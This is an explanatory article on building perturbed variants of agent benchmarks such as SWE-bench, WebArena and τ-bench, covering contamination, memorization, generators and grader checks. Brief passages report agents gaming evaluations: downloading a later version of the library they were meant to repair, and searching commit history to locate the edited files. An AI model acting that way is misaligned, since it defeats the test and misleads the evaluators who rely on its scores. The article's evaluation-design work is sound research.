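# Building perturbed variants of established agent benchmarks

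## What a perturbed benchmark variant is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It issues a command, click or tool call, reads the result, and chooses its next action. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way to score them, and developers compare models by the share of tasks each one completes. The best-known benchmarks are public and stay the same from one model to the next, so a good score does not show whether an agent would still succeed if a button were elsewhere on the page or an order had a different number.

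A perturbed variant is a changed copy of a benchmark task that helps answer that question. Its builder starts from an existing task, called the source task, and changes something around it, such as a page layout, some stored records, the text of the code, a tool's name, or a simulated customer's manner. The variant keeps the same goal and a reliable way to grade the result. The canonical version is the published, unchanged form of the task.

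### The parts of an agent benchmark

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) describes the common pattern, in which an agent works on a task in a given environment with a given set of tools, and the benchmark then grades the outcome. Separating these parts a little further helps when altering a task.

The instruction is the text that states the goal. The environment is the software in which the agent acts, such as a code repository, a website or a desktop. Its starting state is everything it contains when the run begins, including database rows and open windows. Tools are the actions available to the agent, such as running a shell command or calling a function that cancels an order. The grader determines whether the run succeeded by running tests, comparing the final state with a stored correct one, or having another language model judge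 the answer. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It is part of the agent, not the task, so a fair comparison between a task and its variant uses the same scaffold for both.

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a score, and both apply to variants. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity requires that a passing grade means the agent succeeded. An edit can break either one. For example, moving a button out of reach makes the task impossible, and renaming something the grader depends on causes correct runs to fail.

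### The benchmarks that builders most often perturb

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix issues in real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail before the fix and should pass afterwards. The others pass both before and after, and check that the edit hasn't broken unrelated functions. Many of the original tasks turned out to be unfair because the issue text was vague or the tests were ones that valid solutions could fail. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers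 screened 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. The company released 500 in which no reviewer had found a serious fault, and this subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the one usually reported.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a set of working websites that the evaluator runs on their own machines. The sites are a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, plus a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Scripts reset them all to the same starting state. The benchmark's 812 tasks come from filling in the blanks in 241 templates, such as "create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one". For questions, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For actions, a small program checks the site's database or pages, for example to see whether a post appeared in the right forum.

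*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks that take place on a full Ubuntu desktop with real applications, such as Chrome, the LibreOffice office programs and the image editor GIMP. Each task has a configuration file that prepares a virtual machine by downloading files, opening programs and arranging windows, so the agent often starts partway through a user's work. The agent acts through mouse and keyboard. Afterwards, a script written for that task fetches the resulting file, setting or cookie and checks it.

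*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), also spelled tau-bench, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which the agent is a customer-service representative. The agent has a written policy to follow, tools for reading and changing a database, and a customer to talk to. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from an instruction that the agent cannot read. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until it allowed only one correct final database. A run scores 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. A successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent asks.

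### One task and four variants of it

The retail domain of τ-bench includes a tool named `modify_pending_order_address`. In an invented task that uses it, a customer named Yara Silva wants the shipping address on order #W1000001 changed from 412 Oak Street in San Antonio to 730 Elm Avenue in Austin. Under the retail policy, the agent must first identify her by email address, or by name and zip code. It must then check that the order's status is "pending", describe the change, and obtain an explicit yes before calling the tool. In the correct final database, that order has the Austin address and nothing else has changed. A separate tool changes the default address in a customer's profile, and an agent that also updates the profile fails the task.

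| Variant | What the builder changes | Correct final database |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | On a web version of the task, the "Edit address" button moves from the top of the order page into a menu labelled "Delivery" | As in the source task |
| Data | The customer's name, the order number and both addresses get new values | New values, reached by the same procedure |
| Tool interface | `modify_pending_order_address` becomes `update_shipping_destination` | As in the source task |
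| User | Silva complains about a delay first, and gives the street number only when the agent asks for it | As in the source task |

The layout variant needs a web shop like the one WebArena hosts, since τ-bench has no web pages. The correct record stays the same, but the grader may need changes. Some WebArena graders use the name of a page element to find the text they check, so a new layout that renames the element would cause correct runs to be graded as failures. WebArena can give the agent the page as a screenshot, as HTML, or as an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. Moving a button a few centimetres changes the screenshot but may leave the accessibility tree unchanged, in which case an agent that reads only the tree receives the same input as in the original task.

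In data variants, the correct answer usually changes, and the builder has to recompute it. The answer stays the same if the edit touches only records that the task never uses, but if the order number and address change, the stored solution must change to match. Small edits can also do more than the builder intended. If Silva has a second pending order, an instruction that mentions only "my order" no longer has one correct outcome. If the status of her order changes from "pending" to "processed", the policy forbids the request, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. This status change creates a different task, and one that is easy to grade incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes τ-bench tasks whose correct outcome is a refusal.

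A meaning-preserving edit leaves the goal, the needed information and the correct outcome unchanged. Renaming a tool qualifies if a thin layer of code passes calls under the new name to the old function, because the customer's order, the policy and the result stay the same. The builder should still search for other places where the old name occurs, such as τ-bench's stored solutions, which list tool calls by name. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a harsher edit that changes the capitals in the advertised name, adds a hyphen or substitutes a plausible alternative, while the program behind it stays the same. This edit is not meaning-preserving. The description the agent reads no longer matches the interface it calls, and the agent has to recover from the mismatch.

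A language model writes the simulated customer's messages afresh in each run, so their wording varies even in the canonical version. A deliberate user variant therefore changes the simulator's instruction. Barres and colleagues do something similar in the telecom domain, where they give some customers a persona with little technical knowledge. The outcome stays the same as long as the customer has the same facts and gives them when asked. If the customer cannot supply an email address or a zip code, the task becomes impossible, because the agent may not proceed without identifying her.

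Xu and colleagues turn these cautions into a procedure. A second language model compares each edited task with its original and checks that the edit changed exactly one thing, kept the same goal, left at least one way to succeed and did not stop the task from running. They discard and regenerate any edited task that fails these checks. Edited tasks that pass stay paired with their originals and keep the benchmark's own grader, except when the edit removes necessary information. In that case, they also require the agent to ask for the information before the simulated user supplies it.

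### Neighbouring kinds of change

A newly collected task, unlike a perturbed variant, has no original to compare it with. Jimenez and colleagues point out that their pipeline can keep collecting GitHub issues, including ones that appear after a model's training, whose solutions the model cannot have seen. This is a good defence against leaked answers. But if an agent does worse on the new issues, they may simply be harder. A variant keeps most of the original task unchanged, so a difference in performance has fewer possible explanations.

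Harder tasks add work, as in τ²-bench, whose telecom tasks combine small faults such as airplane mode being on. Barres and colleagues use the number of faults as a rough measure of difficulty. A task with three faults requires more diagnosis and more repairs than a task with one, so a lower score is unsurprising. A variant may also turn out harder, but added work is not its purpose, and builders have to check for it. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) is a borderline case. It takes existing tasks that an agent could finish alone and adds deliberate gaps that only the user can fill. In one group of tasks, the original goal becomes impossible, and the agent must notice this, tell the user and pursue a substitute goal, which the grader checks. These tasks are built the way variants are, but their goal is no longer the source task's, so a fall in score would partly measure a skill that the source task never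 required.

Repairing a grader, by contrast, keeps the task and changes the verdicts. One SWE-bench Verified task, from the code-checking tool pylint, has tests that import a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue text never mentions that name, so a sound fix that uses any other name fails. Rewriting those tests or dropping the task would improve the benchmark without producing a variant. Repair should come before perturbation, because a variant inherits the faults of its source. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains tasks with no solution or no single correct outcome after revision.

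### Contamination, memorization and overfitting

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks, their solutions or their source material in a model's training data. SWE-bench's design exposes it to contamination because its issues and fixes come from public repositories that many model developers train on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, because those students will do better than students who saw nothing, even if they don't memorize the answers.

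Memorization is narrower than contamination. It means success that depends on recalling such material rather than working out the task. A model may have seen a fix in training and still reason its way to the repair, so contamination alone does not establish memorization, and it is hard to say whether a lower score on variants does. The pylint task was never fairly solvable, because a model that understands the bug still has to guess the name `get_annotation` unless it recalls the original fix. If a builder renames the function throughout the repository and its tests, the recalled name no longer helps and the score falls.

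An agent can also find an answer during the evaluation. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from training-data contamination, because it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Its examples include agents that downloaded a later version of the library they were supposed to repair. Changing the task's surface details does little to prevent this if the agent still has network access.

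Overfitting to a benchmark means that a model, prompt or scaffold has become so adjusted to one set of tasks that its score overstates how well it would do on similar ones. This can happen without leaked answers. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best WebArena score has fitted the prompt to WebArena's sites, perhaps including where its shop lists past orders. Popular benchmarks are prone to this kind of overfitting. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by September 2025, all scored on the same 500 tasks. Their count shows how much selection has taken place against one fixed set, but not that any entry overfitted.

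### Why people build variants

The most practical reason to perturb a benchmark is to test robustness. Websites get redesigned, and companies rename their interfaces and forget to update documents. Xu and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that reads an outdated policy and approves a refund the current rules prohibit. Someone testing robustness wants edits that resemble what happens in use, including missing or false information.

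A builder testing for memorization needs an edit that makes a recalled answer useless without changing the task's difficulty, since any added difficulty would lower the score of even a model that had memorized nothing.

Variants can also keep a benchmark in use. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing contamination and faulty tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Replacements are expensive to make and have their own defects, whereas a variant reuses an environment and a grader that people have already examined. Some tools for making variants already exist. Yao and colleagues filled τ-bench's customer database with a script that draws names, addresses and payment methods at random, and it could produce 10,000 customers as easily as the 500 they used. This script is a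 simple generator, meaning a template, program or model-driven pipeline that produces variants. Recording its random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, lets another team reproduce the same records. However, the customer instructions and stored solutions refer to particular people and orders, so a new database is unusable until the builder regenerates them to match.

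## Choosing what to change and what to keep

Before editing anything, a builder has to decide what a lower score on the variants should indicate. For example, deleting the order number from a customer's request can test whether an agent asks for it, but it is a poor test of memorization because it makes the task harder for every agent.

### How the purpose limits the edits

Edits that preserve meaning are suitable for testing an agent's robustness. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Python code without changing its behaviour, for example by swapping the two branches of an "if" statement, and then has the agent fix the same bug.

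The builder may also add realistic noise, but needs evidence that such noise occurs. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its noise types from logs of people using agents. The types include vague or contradictory instructions, changes of topic, and tools that fail or return truncated data. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with the issue texts in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The real requests stated only the problem, sometimes with incidental details, in 88% of cases, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. Cutting an issue text down to the problem is therefore realistic, but it does not preserve meaning, since the agent loses information.

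Realism matters much less in a memorization test, as long as the edit keeps the model from relying on recall without making the task harder. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) renames the files, classes and functions that the agent sees, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, but keeps the bug and the tests the same. No company would rename its code this way, but a model that remembers the old names gets no help from them. To check whether the edits themselves make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also applied them to a held-out control of 110 tasks created after the model's release. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of these tasks both with and without the edits, though it needed 8% more actions with them.

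A recovery test may remove or falsify information, because it measures whether the agent notices the fault and repairs it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) deletes one or two pieces of information from a task's instructions and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user. A deletion can create a different but valid task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", and an agent that does exactly this fails the original grader. Pu and colleagues therefore run agents on every candidate before accepting it. They made 233 candidates from 13 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. Agents always failed on 146 of them, had mixed results on 54, and reliably guessed the missing information on 15. Pu and colleagues discarded the other 18 because they had become new tasks.

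### AgentPerturb's four targets and three types of edit

AgentPerturb, the 2026 framework by Xu and colleagues, covers both robustness and recovery. Each variant makes information missing, redundant or incorrect in one of the four places where an agent gets it, called targets: the user's utterance, the procedures the agent should follow, the context carried over from earlier work, and the tool contract (the published names, arguments and descriptions of the agent's tools). The four targets and three kinds of change give twelve families of edit, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with one coding task.

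| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User utterance | The requested cache lifetime disappears | An earlier deployment request appears as well | The target branch changes from "main" to "release" |
| Procedures | A required approval condition disappears | An obsolete review process sits beside the current one | "Test before merge" becomes "merge before test" |
| Carried-over context | The earlier error trace disappears | Talk about an unrelated repository appears | The notes assign a setting to the wrong module |
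| Tool contract | A required argument disappears | Duplicate names for one operation appear | The advertised name has a hyphen where the real one has an underscore |

Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, whose long tasks involve several software applications. Ten models attempted each original task once and one variant of it from each family, for a total of 300 variant runs per model on each benchmark. All ten used the Codex CLI scaffold. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon tasks are pass or fail.

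Every model did worse on the variants of both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a drop of 15.3 percentage points (21.8%), and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a drop of 6.6 points (26.4%). The relative loss was larger on Toolathlon even though its score fell by fewer points.

Models that scored well on the original tasks did not always score well on the variants. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but on the variants Hunyuan-3-High scored 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 36.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of the ten models, 88.0, and the largest drop, to 47.0.

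The most harmful edits differed between the benchmarks, judging by the five models with scores for every family on both. On APEX-Agents, the most harmful target was the procedures and the most harmful type was redundant information, but several families did similar damage. On Toolathlon, the most harmful target was the user's utterance and the most harmful type was missing information, mostly because of one family, which removes information from the user's request.

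Some of the damage does not appear in success rates. In a case study of Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs on variants used 73% more tokens on average than successful runs on the original tasks, and the model achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. The median token count hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. Successful runs used the most tokens on variants with incorrect tool contracts.

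### What the AgentPerturb averages measure

The two average losses measure both robustness and added difficulty. To generate a "missing" variant, Xu and colleagues instruct a model to remove something the task needs, so that an agent following the text blindly cannot finish. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate the value that an acquisition adds to the buyer. The answer is the buyer's valuation multiple minus the multiple paid, times the target's earnings: (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The variant deletes the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The agent could still find the figure in two places in a slide deck, or ask for it. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0. This failure would matter in a bank, but the original task did not require the agent to notice a gap in its notes.

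"Incorrect" covers edits of very different severity. A misspelt word hardly hinders a competent reader, but a false procedure forces the agent to choose between conflicting sources. The branch example in the table may even change the goal. If nothing else in the task mentions "main", an agent that works on "release" has done what the user asked, and a grader that checks for "main" will fail it. Xu and colleagues' rules forbid edits that make a different answer correct, so their checking step should reject this edit.

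Adding redundant information is the closest of the three types to a pure robustness test. The agent still has every fact it needs, though it may have to read several hundred more words. This type was the most harmful on APEX-Agents, so missing facts cannot explain the whole loss on that benchmark, but they explain much more of the loss on Toolathlon. A builder who borrows this design should report the three types separately, because an average would combine different effects.

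APEX-Agents tasks come without any earlier conversation, so a model wrote a plausible one and then corrupted it to create the carried-over context. The variant therefore makes two changes to the original task, adding a conversation and corrupting it. A third condition, with the conversation added but left intact, would separate the effects of these changes.

The original score also rests on only 25 pass-or-fail tasks, each run once, so a single Toolathlon task is worth four points. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the original tasks, for a score of 12.0, and scored 7.1 on the variants, a relative loss of 40.8%. If it had failed one of those three, the relative loss would have been 11%. Running twelve variants of each task adds more runs but doesn't increase the number of underlying tasks. The 25 are the tasks, out of Toolathlon's 79, for which every run finished within the computing budget, so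 they aren't a random sample.

Xu and colleagues attribute any difference within a pair to the edit, which is too strong a claim for single runs. Mahmud and colleagues point out that an agent can pass the original and fail the variant by chance, so they ran each agent 20 times on each original task. All ten models scored lower after the AgentPerturb edits on both benchmarks, so the edits very likely hurt performance, but the ranking of the models is much less certain.

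### One change at a time or several together

Changing one thing at a time lets a benchmark builder identify what caused a drop in performance. On bug-fixing tasks, the short, casual requests that Kim and colleagues modelled on real ones lowered success by 9.1 points on average across seven models. To find out whether the casual wording or the lost information was responsible, they tested four of the models on issues that were reworded but kept all the information, and found no significant effect. They then removed one kind of information after another. Removing the incidental details, the description of the user's software environment, and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered success by 1.8 points in total. Also removing the statement of what the software should do instead lowered it by another 8.0 points. An agent developer can use this result by, for instance, having the agent ask for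 the desired behaviour when a user leaves it out.

The argument for combining changes is that they occur together in real use, and that adding up their separate effects doesn't reliably predict the combined effect. Chen and colleagues tested four edits separately and then together. The edits were rewriting the issue text, renaming, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code around the bug. For GPT-5.4-mini, the four separate drops in score added up to 12.0 points, and the combined drop was 11.2. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the separate drops added up to 11.6 points, but the combined drop was only 6.0, the same as for renaming alone.

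An average can stay almost the same while many individual outcomes change. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) gave simulated robots six kinds of disturbance, such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. They tested 400 starting situations under each disturbance alone and then under all six at the same strengths. At medium strength, the control model OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one in 54 situations. In 55 others, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These two groups almost cancel out, so the overall pass rates differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, even though the outcome changed in more than a quarter of the situations.

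Language-model agents may behave differently from robots. They also vary more from run to run, so a builder who repeats this comparison with them needs several runs per condition to avoid mistaking random variation for an interaction between edits.

Testing every combination soon requires many runs, since four edits that are each on or off give 16 conditions. Testing only the canonical version, each edit alone and all four together takes six conditions, which is enough to detect that the edits interact but not to find out which ones do. Mahmud and colleagues instead apply three transformations to each variant, drawn at random from a catalogue of 14. This samples many combinations without testing each one separately. Across 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the largest average drop was 6.7 points, but the design cannot identify which transformation was responsible. If a builder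 can use only one design, single edits are better for explaining or fixing a weakness, and a realistic mixture is better for predicting performance in use.

### Mild or strong edits

Mild edits are easier to defend as fair than strong ones and leave less doubt about what caused a drop in performance, but the drop may be too small to measure. Testing several strengths shows whether performance declines steadily or collapses at some point. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines three levels for rewording a task. The light level swaps in synonyms, the medium level adds reordering and distracting text, and the heavy level adds paraphrase and corrections. For tool faults, the levels are failure rates of 5–10%, 15–20% and 25–30% per call.

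Such scales need care. The medium rewording adds a new kind of edit to the light one, so the two differ in the type of edit as well as the amount. A fixed failure rate also affects long tasks more. If calls fail independently 10% of the time, an agent that makes five calls has a 59% chance of seeing no failures, and one that makes twenty has a 12% chance.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Among the tool-contract variants that Xu and colleagues gave to Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description with a false one lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a false description triggers no error message. Each group had only about 20 variants, and the groups contained different tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they are still a good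 reason not to rank edits by how much text they change.

If edits are too extensive, agents may notice and undo them. In some of their transformations, Mahmud and colleagues add unused code containing words from the issue text, so that a search for those words finds decoys. When too many files contained decoys, agents often noticed and restored the repository to its earlier state, so the researchers capped each pass at ten files. They also describe generators that would rewrite 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the eligible places in each chosen file, but have run only the 70% setting.

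A builder can also search for the edits that hurt performance most. Wang and colleagues tuned the prompt of their noise generator to hurt one strong agent, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping tasks solvable, then used the same prompt for every model. On τ²-Bench, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with noisy tools and to 72% with a noisy user. Such tuning is useful for finding weaknesses, but it makes the scores a bad estimate of everyday performance. Although the types of noise came from real logs, the noise an agent meets in everyday use isn't tuned to make it fail.

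Every model that Wang and colleagues tested on τ²-Bench performed worse with noisy tools than with noisy users, but that ranking depends on how strong each kind of noise was. There is no common unit for comparing the strength of a vague request with that of a truncated tool result. Sawada and Kasahara could scale camera angles and lighting against physical ranges, but they had no such measure for reworded instructions. The same doubt applies to which targets rank worst in AgentPerturb.

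### Near the solution or anywhere

In a coding task, editing the files that the agent must repair tests whether it can read unfamiliar code or is relying on a remembered version. Editing other files tests whether the agent can find the code it must repair.

In Chen and colleagues' results, edits that cover the whole repository seem to lower scores more than local ones. Renaming throughout lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while reordering or rewriting code only where the reference solution makes its changes lowered them by 0.8 to 3.4. However, the edits differ in type as well as location, so the comparison cannot show which of these matters. Mahmud and colleagues outline a cleaner experiment, not yet run, that would apply the same mix of transformations only to the files that need fixing, and then only to all the others.

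Edits confined to the solution can also reveal where it is. One agent in Mahmud and colleagues' study looked through the commit history and found the transformations in the latest commit. If that commit had changed only the files to be fixed, the agent would have learned where to look. A builder should hide the edit history or make harmless changes in other files too.

In web tasks, the choice is similarly which stage of the agent's action cycle to change. *StressWeb* (2026) separates changes to what the agent sees, what an action means, and how reliably the site carries it out. It keeps the instruction fixed and also runs each task on an unchanged site, so a drop in performance under one group of changes points to the stage where the agent went wrong.

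### Matched pairs or separate sets

Pairing each variant with its source task keeps differences between tasks out of the comparison and also shows which tasks' results changed. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 source tasks and 54 of their variants. Six tasks may have gone from pass to fail, or 20 may have done so while 14 went from fail to pass. The second pattern suggests either an unstable agent or edits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, and repeated runs can tell these apart.

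A memorization test also needs the canonical version, since a recalled answer would help there. Mahmud and colleagues run 20 different variants of each task, once each. For a fixed number of runs, this gives the most precise estimate of the average effect but little information about any particular variant.

Separate sets suit a builder who only wants to know how well an agent works under certain conditions. Kim and colleagues' fixed benchmark has one version of each of 381 tasks, in the proportions they found among real requests, and a developer can run it without the originals. Separate sets are also safer for agents that keep a memory between runs, since these agents could reuse a source task's solution on its variant. However, a difference in scores between two separate sets may come from the tasks in them.

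Pairing doesn't protect against a biased choice of source tasks. Builders often keep only tasks that agents can already solve, because a score can't drop on a task the agent already fails. Pu and colleagues kept tasks from the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas only if three reference models had each solved them at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of those models, so its score on the unedited tasks is 100% by construction. Its score fell to 47% on the variants and recovered to 78% when it could question the user. Claude had solved some of the source tasks only by luck and would have failed them on a second try even without an edit, so the drop overstates the effect of the edits. Running the source tasks again after choosing them, and using only the new runs as the baseline, removes this error.

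## Producing variants with templates, programs and language models

A builder can write variants by hand, but a suite with several variants of each of several hundred tasks usually needs a generator. A template has blanks that a program fills with new values. A rule-based program edits existing code, data or configuration wherever a rule applies. A language-model pipeline has a model propose each edit and then checks the result. These three kinds of generator fail in different ways, so they need different checks.

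### Templates

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) has 116 task templates for 20 Android apps, such as "Send a text message to {phone_number} with message: {message}." Before each run, a program draws a number and a message, prepares the phone, and puts both values into the instruction. After the run, the grader searches the phone's message database for that message to that number, and a cleanup step restores the phone. The instruction and the grader receive the same values, so the expected outcome is correct whatever the program draws. A random seed fixes the draw. The benchmark also fixes the phone model and app versions, and sets the clock to 15:34 on 15 October 2023 at the start of every task.

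New values for a task template, such as phone numbers, are easy to generate. Most of the work goes into writing graders that stay correct for all of them, and even these graders are sometimes wrong. *MAPLE* (2026), which tests a phone agent on AndroidWorld, reports that some checks reject valid alternative ways to complete a task and that brittle parameters make some tasks fail outright.

New values can also change how hard a task is. In 2024, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks under three seeds. Part of that spread is chance, because the agent's results varied even when the values stayed the same. Rawles and colleagues therefore repeated a selection of tasks, some with fixed values and some with fresh ones. The agent never completed certain tasks with the fixed values but solved them fairly often with other values, so a single seed can make a task look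 beyond an agent's ability.

For WebArena's 241 templates, people chose the values for each blank and wrote the expected answers, with two annotators for each question and a third to settle disagreements. In one task, the agent must find the customer who has cancelled the most orders, and the stored answer is just the name "Samantha Jones". A builder who adds cancelled orders to the database has to work out the answer again. Some handwritten answers are also wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a web agent, corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 23 failed WebArena runs and found that the agent had behaved acceptably in five of them. *WebChoreArena* (2025), whose 117 templates follow WebArena's method, attributes some wrong verdicts on WebArena to vague instructions, and a vague phrase in a template appears in every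 task made from it.

Two tasks from the same template may also need very different amounts of work. Zhou and colleagues compare copying one named code repository with copying all of Facebook's repositories. GPT-4 completed every task from only four of the 61 templates they examined.

A program can compute the answers so that a person doesn't have to. One task in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) is to sort a list of apartments by price and report the first one. The task comes with a short program that gets the answer from the site's own data, so the program still works after the prices change.

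Existing benchmarks often lack such programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) used a language model and a fixed validation program to make variants of OSWorld tasks. After a filter removed infeasible tasks, 332 of the 369 remained. All 332 allowed a new starting state, but only 93 allowed new values in the request. For 161 of the other 239, the grader compares the agent's work with a reference file that the researchers could not regenerate.

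### Filtering 200 combinations of one shopping task

Suppose a template reads "Put the cheapest {product} in my cart, but spend no more than $40." The builder has 10 products, 5 price tables and 4 page themes, which gives 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations. Each product comes in a few models, and the grader checks that the cart contains the cheapest one. The customer's cart already holds two items from an earlier visit, one of which is a Cove desk lamp. For the desk lamp, the five price tables give these results:

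| Price table | Arlo | Brix | Cove | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $34 | $29 | $38 | Brix in the cart |
| 2 | $27 | $31 | $36 | Arlo in the cart |
| 3 | $32 | $32 | $39 | Ambiguous, because two lamps tie |
| 4 | $44 | $47 | $52 | Impossible within the budget |
| 5 | $35 | $33 | $24 | Already solved, because a Cove is in the cart |

A program can find all three faults from the data before any agent runs. It only needs to check the 50 pairs of product and price table, because the theme doesn't affect the prices or the cart. Each pair appears in four themes, so if 4 pairs have no model within the budget, 3 have a tie, and 2 pass the grader in the starting state, these faults remove 16, 12 and 8 combinations, leaving 164 of the 200.

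The themes need a different test, in which a script opens each remaining combination in a browser, goes to the right product and clicks "Add to cart". In the compact theme, a banner covers that button on the kettle's page. One of the kettle's five price tables had already been removed because of a tie, so the banner rules out 4 more combinations and leaves 160.

To recompute the correct outcome for each variant, the program drops every lamp above $40, sorts the rest by price and takes the first. It has to use the prices that the page displays, because a $38 lamp may exceed the budget if one theme adds sales tax. A person should check a sample of the outcomes, because a mistake in this program would affect every variant.

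D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, automate similar filters for DigiWorld, their phone benchmark. They also derive some conditions from the templates. For example, if a template mentions the first room in a smart home, the filter requires the database to contain a room.

Filtering leaves some products with fewer combinations than others. The desk lamp keeps two price tables and so 8 combinations, while a product with no faults keeps 20. A builder who samples evenly from the 160 would rarely test lamps. Drawing the product first and then one of its remaining combinations avoids this. The impossible cases could become a separate set of tasks in which the agent should report that nothing fits the budget.

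The 160 variants share one sentence and one procedure, and they have at most 41 different correct outcomes, so they are far from 160 independent tests however the builder samples them.

### Programs that edit by rule

A rule-based program reads existing code, databases or configuration into a structured form, finds the places where a rule applies, picks some of them using a random seed, and edits them. It then runs the tests or the stored solution to check that the task still works. Mahmud and colleagues rewrite Python repositories this way.

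The difficult part is updating everything that depends on the edited item. If a shop's `price` field becomes `unit_price`, the program also has to change the tools that read the field, the pages that show it and the grader.

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) handles these dependencies with a graph. In its system, ProEvolve, each node is a data field, such as a user ID or an order ID, and each edge is a relation between fields or a tool that leads from one to another. ProEvolve makes three types of edit. "Completion" adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, along with the records and tools it needs. "Saturation" adds a shortcut, such as one tool that goes straight from a customer to the products they bought. "Deprecation" removes a tool or field. The graph shows which other parts each edit affects.

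ProEvolve is a hybrid in which a language model chooses each edit and writes the code for it, while the graph limits what the model can do. Automated tests check the code, and a version with a broken tool cannot be edited further. Of 150 edited shops, 144 had no broken tools. In one of the other six, the model had omitted the import for a standard date function, which made 36 tests fail.

ProEvolve's main weakness as a method for building perturbed variants is that it draws new tasks for each version of the shop. GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop and 77% after the shortcut edit. Li and colleagues treat such differences as effects of the edit. They balance easy, medium and hard tasks, but the new tasks may still have been easier. Running the same tasks in both versions, wherever the necessary tools are still available, would show whether the edit caused the difference.

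Checking the source task also helps when edits are made by rules. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) check by hand whether each web task will keep its goal, the objects it concerns, the functions it needs and its success criteria. They run the scripts that alter the site only on tasks that pass.

### Language-model pipelines

A language model can write edits that are hard to express as rules. In the shopping task, it might add a remark that the agent should ignore, such as that the customer's flatmate owns an Arlo lamp. The usual loop has five steps.

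1. **Propose.** The model receives the source task, a description of what may change and some examples, and returns a specific edit. Xu and colleagues first have DeepSeek-V4-Pro choose an edit that suits the task, so that only tasks with callable tools get tool edits.
2. **Apply.** A program inserts the edit and leaves everything else alone. The pipeline in *AgentAbstain* (2026) changes exactly one element of each task.
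3. **Review.** A second model checks the edit, as in AgentPerturb. It should reject "my flatmate wants an Arlo", which may change whom the lamp is for.
4. **Execute.** The pipeline runs a known solution and confirms that the grader accepts it. It also runs solutions that should fail.
5. **Regenerate.** If any check fails, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

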